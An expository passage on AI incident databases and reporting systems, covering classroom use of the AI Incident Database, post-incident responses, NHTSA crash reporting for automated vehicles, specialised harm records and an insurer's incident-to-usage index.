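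These examples describe what the founders hoped for. Large accounting firms, consultancies and law firms had asked to collaborate before the database opened. This suggests some demand from risk officers, but it isn't evidence that anyone changed a product.

### A university class

Feffer, Martelaro and Heidari (2023) report the best direct test of the database as a teaching tool in *The AI Incident Database as an Educational Tool*. They built an 80-minute lesson around it for a graduate course on the social and ethical effects of AI. Each student browsed a different page of ten incidents, chose one, and noted who was responsible, who was harmed and what happened afterwards. Teams of four then looked for an incident missing from the database and submitted a report on it.

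Thirty-six students answered a questionnaire before or after the lesson, and 30 answered both. Two-thirds said the database had made them more motivated to take the course. The rest reported no change, mostly because they were already keen.

The questionnaires also asked which value was most urgent for people who deploy AI. Before the lesson, students most often chose fairness or safety. Afterwards, more of them chose safety or accountability, and fewer chose fairness, privacy or transparency. Feffer and colleagues suspect that the students had seen many accidents involving self-driving cars and noticed that the people responsible for incidents rarely faced serious consequences.

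Some students became less concerned about fairness relative to other problems after using the database, even though it contained many discrimination cases. This suggests that a broad record won't necessarily make people care more about fairness. One possible reason is that the students already knew about fairness problems. Many had said beforehand that they wanted to learn about fairness, while none had named safety, so the crashes may have surprised them more.

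Some students learned about harms that an archive of only physical harms would leave out. One had worried about facial recognition for years but did not realise that entertainment venues used it until reading about two incidents in which Radio City Music Hall and Madison Square Garden turned lawyers away.

The study is small and had no control group. Two of the researchers also taught the course, so students may have given the answers they thought their teachers wanted. Students answered the second questionnaire within three days, which is too soon to tell whether the lesson affected anything they later built. The study also didn't compare the database with a narrow record, so it can't show that the database's broad scope made it a better teaching tool.

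### Who responds after harm

Engineers have found the database less useful than its founders hoped, because news stories seldom explain why a system failed. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) accept this criticism in *From Incidents to Insights* and instead use the news stories to study what companies, victims and lawmakers did after an incident. Their study covers 962 incidents and 4,743 reports.

One exception to the lack of technical detail is a crash in which an automated car killed a pedestrian. The researcher Carl Macrae was able to identify 24 sources of risk, ranging from the technology to the organisation behind it, because official investigators had examined the crash and published their findings. Most incidents have no such investigation. Physical crashes are more useful to engineers partly because governments already pay people to investigate them.

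The database's editors tried to fill the gap by collecting official responses from the companies involved. They marked 163 reports on 48 incidents as responses, but Richards and colleagues found that only five were proactive statements from a developer or an organisation using the system. Even those five lacked the technical detail that another engineer would need. The other 158 were mostly comments that journalists had obtained from companies, or reactions from others, such as victims and politicians.

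One known organisation had both built and used the system in 45% of all incidents, but in only 33% of those with a response. Incidents in which nobody could identify who built or who used the system made up 9% of the database and 29% of those with a response. Four-fifths of these unattributed incidents involved deepfakes.

In one incident, fake nude images of girls circulated at a high school in Westfield, New Jersey. Parents wrote to one another and demanded action from the school. The police opened an investigation but could not obtain the images. A 14-year-old who said she was among the victims started a charity and lobbied in Washington with her mother. The state promised new laws, and two members of Congress reintroduced a bill against sharing such images. Richards and colleagues argue that people pushed for new laws because the existing ones offered victims so little.

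Companies also appear to respond more seriously to other organisations than to ordinary users. Microsoft published a blog post when its chatbot Tay began posting racist messages in 2016, but it opened an official inquiry within a month when another of its products harmed an organisation. This pattern is plausible, but the evidence comes from very few cases, and with only 48 incidents to compare, a handful of new ones could also change the percentages.

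A study of this kind needs a broad record. An archive limited to physical harm would keep the Tesla crashes, including several in which a car hit an emergency vehicle and journalists blamed the company rather than the driver. It would leave out the deepfakes, which produced the clearest evidence of how victims and lawmakers react when there is nobody to sue. It would also hide a gap that worried Richards and colleagues, who found only one response to incidents in which government systems had harmed the public, although some of these were wrongful arrests.

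### Learning and accountability

A pilot who nearly lands on the wrong runway can report the mistake to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). NASA removes names from the reports, and with some exceptions the FAA cannot use the reports to penalise anyone. Pilots and other aviation workers have sent in more than two million reports since 1975, many of them about dangers that were not known from any other source.

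Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, reviewed incident reporting systems in nine US industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They found that a reporting system could in theory help people learn from mistakes and hold them responsible, but few systems do both because the two goals call for opposite designs.

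| Design choice | For learning | For accountability |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives reports | A body with no power to punish | A regulator |
| Whether reporting is compulsory | Usually not | Usually, for companies |
| Whether the reporter's name is known | Often hidden | Usually known, if the reporter is a company |
| Which events matter most | Near misses and small faults, as well as harm | Severe harm |
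| What happens next | Experts share lessons | Officials investigate and may impose penalties |

Near misses are useful for learning because they are so common. In one hospital that Wei and Heim mention, 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1% caused major harm. A system that recorded only serious injuries would have left out nearly all of these reports.

Accountability also has measurable benefits. Wei and Heim cite Kesari (2023), who studied state laws that require companies to report data breaches to the attorney general. Identity theft complaints fell by an average of 10.1% under these laws, possibly because companies took more care when they knew they would have to disclose breaches.

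The aviation model is hard to copy. American railways set up a similar system, also run by NASA, but only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined. Wei and Heim doubt that AI companies would be more willing to take part, because these companies compete fiercely and guard technical details. Trade unions help run some of aviation's other voluntary programmes, but AI companies have almost no unions.

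Confidential reporting also suits some kinds of harm better than others. If a pilot's mistake injured nobody, hiding the pilot's name does not hurt the passengers. But suppose a bank's engineer confidentially reports that a lending model has been denying loans to women who should have qualified. Other banks may learn from the report, but the women cannot ask for compensation unless someone tells them. A confidential system for harms to fairness would therefore need a separate way to notify the people affected, which might discourage engineers from reporting.

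### Safety and rights reports

Most of the systems that Wei and Heim reviewed do not accept reports about both safety and rights. They suggest this is because people, not machines, committed most rights violations in the past, so systems for reporting technical failures did not need to cover them. The two kinds of report also call for different expertise. An engineer can examine a faulty valve, but investigating discrimination means comparing how a system treated different groups and knowing what the law requires.

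The reporting systems Wei and Heim reviewed concentrate on safety, but this is weak evidence against a broad record because they chose industries known for physical danger. A review of equality regulators would presumably find few reports of physical accidents. Wei and Heim's review shows that combined systems are unusual, but it includes too few of them to show whether they work badly. They also point out that one AI incident can involve several kinds of harm, such as a discriminatory output that leads to a physical injury. They leave open whether separate systems or a single one would be better.

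The evidence on vague thresholds is more troubling for anyone who wants companies to report harms to fairness. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) once had unclear rules about which documents on safety defects carmakers had to hand over. Manufacturers denied that defects existed, gave confusing answers and argued that the problems had nothing to do with safety. One later recalled vehicles for the faults it had disputed.

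Companies also exploit gaps in rules that look precise. Some states exempted breaches of encrypted data from their reporting laws, reasonably assuming that thieves could not read it. Companies then failed to report breaches in which thieves had also taken the encryption key. In states that closed this gap, complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%.

A law that required companies to report both hospitalizations and "a significant interference with rights" would probably record injuries more completely than discrimination, because companies could much more easily dispute whether a significant interference had occurred than whether someone had gone to hospital. Legislators could narrow this gap with a measurable test. For example, a rule for recruitment software might require a report whenever one group's success rate fell below a stated fraction of another's. This would catch some innocent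 differences and miss some unfair decisions, but a company could not easily claim to have misunderstood the rule.

### Crash reports for automated vehicles

NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* has used a measurable test since 2021. It requires manufacturers and operators to report certain crashes of vehicles with automated driving or advanced driver assistance. According to Mondaq's *NHTSA to propose rule codifying crash reporting requirements*, these include crashes that killed someone, sent someone to hospital or involved a vulnerable road user, such as a pedestrian, if the technology was on at any point in the 30 seconds before the crash.

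Under the 30-second rule, nobody has to decide whether the software caused a crash before reporting it. Editors of broad archives often struggle with that question. The rule also stops a company from avoiding a report by pointing out that the software handed control to the driver just before impact.

Because the events are so similar, people can compare them and calculate rates. Suppose one company's cars have 12 reportable crashes in 4 million miles and another's have 30 in 15 million. The second company has more crashes but a lower rate, at 2 per million miles compared with 3. Mileage isn't collected under the order, so it has to come from another source, often the company itself. A fair comparison would also account for differences in roads, weather and traffic. Even so, miles driven are a much better measure of exposure than anything available for deepfakes or humiliation.

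Similar events also make a fault easier to spot. In May 2026 NHTSA opened an investigation into Avride, which makes automated driving systems, after identifying 16 crashes in Dallas and Austin. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened preliminary evaluation PE26003 into Avride's automated driving system* describes cars that changed lanes into other vehicles, failed to slow down for stopped ones and hit objects partly blocking the lane. Every car had a safety monitor in the driver's seat, and the only injury was minor. Avride replied that its rate of incidents per mile had steadily fallen.

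In August, less than four months after the investigation began, the company recalled 223 vehicles to replace software that could change lanes or merge without leaving a safe distance. In the published studies of broad archives, no entry about unfairness has led to a comparable investigation and repair. The archives' scope is only part of the reason, since NHTSA can also demand information and oversee recalls.

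The reporting threshold can change even for a narrow record. NHTSA has amended the order three times, and the latest amendment took effect in June 2025. Its chief counsel, Peter Simshauser, said in FleetOwner's *NHTSA loosens autonomous vehicle regulations* (2025) that the change would let manufacturers develop faster and spend less time on "unnecessary process". Less paperwork may be worthwhile, but if fewer crashes qualify, a fall in reports after June 2025 would not prove that the cars had become safer. Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* supported continued mandatory reporting and called it essential to NHTSA's safety work.

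The order also leaves out harms that do not involve a crash. Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the head of NHTSA described a "clear pattern" of self-driving cars interfering with emergency vehicles. According to Popa's *NHTSA demands autonomous vehicle companies fix first responder interference* (2026), the cars had been driving into emergency scenes and blocking ambulances. NHTSA gave developers until the end of the month to present solutions. A patient could die because a robotaxi delayed an ambulance, even if the robotaxi didn't hit anything.

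A narrow record also leaves out harms to fairness and wellbeing. A robotaxi service might avoid poorer neighbourhoods, record passers-by without their knowledge or leave a frightened passenger locked in a stationary car, and none of these would count as a crash. A regulator with a narrow record can still notice other problems, as NHTSA did with the blocked ambulances. But NHTSA could not use its crash reports to tell how often ambulances were blocked or which company's cars were worst.

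### Specialised records of other harms

A narrow record can cover something other than injuries. For example, according to Paeth and colleagues, the Political Deepfakes Incidents Database, which Walker, Schiff and Schiff introduced in 2024, covers synthetic media connected with politics and public debate.

Its narrow scope should make comparison easier. For each fake, a researcher might want to know whom it showed, who shared it and how close to an election it appeared. Those questions wouldn't apply to a warehouse accident, so there is little reason to include them in a broad archive. A specialist can also recognise that two slightly different videos belong to the same campaign.

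Vehicle crashes can be counted per mile driven, but even a database limited to political deepfakes has no comparable total, because nobody knows how many people make. The successful ones may also be those that no journalist has detected. Researchers could use the database to compare known fakes, but not to work out what proportion of fakes do harm.

George Washington University's Database of AI Litigation is narrow because it includes only court cases, but these concern harms as varied as copyright infringement, defamation and discrimination in hiring. Every entry has a court, a claimant, a defendant and a legal claim, so researchers can compare cases even when the harms differ. How easy a record is to analyse may therefore depend on the similarity of its events rather than of its harms.

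### An insurer's measure of risk

Insurers need to know how often AI goes wrong and how much those failures cost. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), researchers and insurance professionals tried to find out whether incidents involving the most advanced AI systems were growing faster or slower than use of those systems. They wanted a measure like road deaths per mile driven.

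They averaged four measures of incidents: entries in the AI Incident Database, lawsuits from the George Washington University database, and figures that OpenAI and Anthropic published about harmful content and banned accounts. They then averaged several measures of use, including the number of people using ChatGPT and Gemini, the amount of text and other data that models processed, and what businesses spent on access to models. They set each measure to 1 in 2023, or in its first available year, to compare growth rather than totals.

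By 2025 the incident index had reached 3.77 and the usage index 19.26. The ratio of incidents to usage was therefore about 0.20, so incidents per unit of use had apparently fallen by about 80%. Without the AI Incident Database, the ratio was 0.31, a fall of 69%. The ratio fell in 44 of the 45 combinations that Trout and colleagues tried.

That makes it fairly safe to say that measured use grew faster than measured incidents. It is much less certain that AI became safer, as Trout and colleagues acknowledge:

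- The index has only three annual figures, and some of the 2023 data are missing.
- It combines harm that happened, harm that companies prevented and harm that claimants allege. A company that gets better at catching abuse will appear to have more incidents.
- Newer models often process far more text to answer a question. This raises measured use, and so lowers the ratio, even if people ask the same questions and suffer the same harms.
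- Many companies keep failures private, and journalists may lose interest in incidents as they become routine.
- The ratio ignores severity. Trout and colleagues note that the worst known cases had progressed from invented refund policies in 2022 to lawsuits over deaths in 2025, so an insurer's losses could rise while the ratio fell.

For insurance, Trout and colleagues want a shared database of bodily injury, property damage, financial loss, discrimination, loss of privacy, damage to reputation and several other harms. They would exclude harm spread across a whole society, because nobody can sue over it and so nobody can make a claim. The database would cover a wrongly rejected job applicant, but not the effect of recommendations on trust in elections.

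Public archives cover many of these harms but lack the details an insurer needs to set a price, such as the cost of the loss, the product version and the system's logs. Companies and insurers have some of that information but tend to keep it to themselves. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, and colleagues argue that everyone would benefit from pooling it. Insurers made the same argument about cyberattacks, but several large ones did not begin sharing data until 2021.

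### Combining broad and narrow records

Governments and archive editors can combine one large mixed list with a set of small ones, as other industries have done in several ways.

One option is to require companies to report the most severe incidents and let anyone report lesser ones voluntarily. Trout and colleagues propose this for AI, with the lesser incidents going into an anonymised database modelled on aviation's. The US also has several levels of reporting for pesticide injuries. Local and state bodies collect cases and pass information to national ones.

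Sorting harms into tiers by severity is difficult because somebody has to compare different kinds of harm, and labellers have agreed poorly on severity. Small losses spread over many people could also stay in the lowest tier, where nobody adds them up, so ten thousand slightly unfair decisions might receive less attention than one broken leg.

Another option is to let people report everything to one office, which passes each case to the right body. The US Coast Guard's National Response Center works this way, sending reports of ecological damage to the Environmental Protection Agency and reports of railway accidents to the Federal Railroad Administration. An AI version could send reports of robotaxi crashes to NHTSA and complaints about recruitment software to an equality regulator. If an incident involved both injury and discrimination, it could send the report to both.

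Routing reports by kind of harm would help members of the public, who can't be expected to know which agency deals with a harmful chatbot. In a European survey that Wei and Heim cite, 81% of consumers who reported a faulty product told the shop or service provider, but only 10% told a public authority. Routing also depends on identifying the kind of harm, which people do fairly consistently, rather than on scoring its severity. But every kind of harm needs a recipient with the power and staff to act, and there might not be one for a report about lost trust in elections.

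With linked specialist databases, the people who understand each type of incident best would record it. The FAA's systems, for example, benefit from several sources of reports on collisions between wildlife and aircraft. They receive reports of an estimated 91% of such collisions involving commercial aircraft, mostly through one channel, though at least ten others contribute. Air traffic staff supply 7% of the reports and add details to another 7% that others have filed.

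A shared identifier for AI incidents could connect a news report about a death with the crash investigation and the family's lawsuit. A researcher could then follow the case through three databases without counting it three times. But matching entries takes considerable work. Even within the litigation database, Trout and colleagues found four disputes that appeared twice, and they had to compare the courts and the facts to confirm the duplicates.

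Without coordination, 22 federal agencies in the United States have created at least 45 cybersecurity reporting requirements, some of which duplicate one another. Companies have to fill in several forms about the same attack, and the results are hard to combine. Specialist AI databases could create the same problems if their maintainers do not agree early on identifiers and basic labels.

### Matching scope to the question

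| Question | Scope needed | Data usually missing |
|---|---|---|
| What could go wrong with a new product? | Broad | Technical causes, and harms that never became public |
| Which company's robotaxis crash most often? | Crashes only | Comparable mileage and road conditions |
| How often do robotaxis obstruct ambulances? | All robotaxi incidents, with or without a crash | Routine reports from emergency crews |
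| Why did a system fail? | Any, if somebody investigated | System logs and the company's own findings |
| Does a system treat one group worse? | Harms to fairness | Results for everyone the system judged, by group |
| Who takes responsibility after harm? | Broad | Private settlements and internal inquiries |
| Whom do political deepfakes target? | Political deepfakes only | Fakes that nobody detected |
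| What should an insurer charge? | Any harm that could lead to a claim | Size of losses, amount of use and private claims |
| Is AI becoming safer overall? | Broad, with separate counts by kind and severity | Consistent reporting and a meaningful measure of use |
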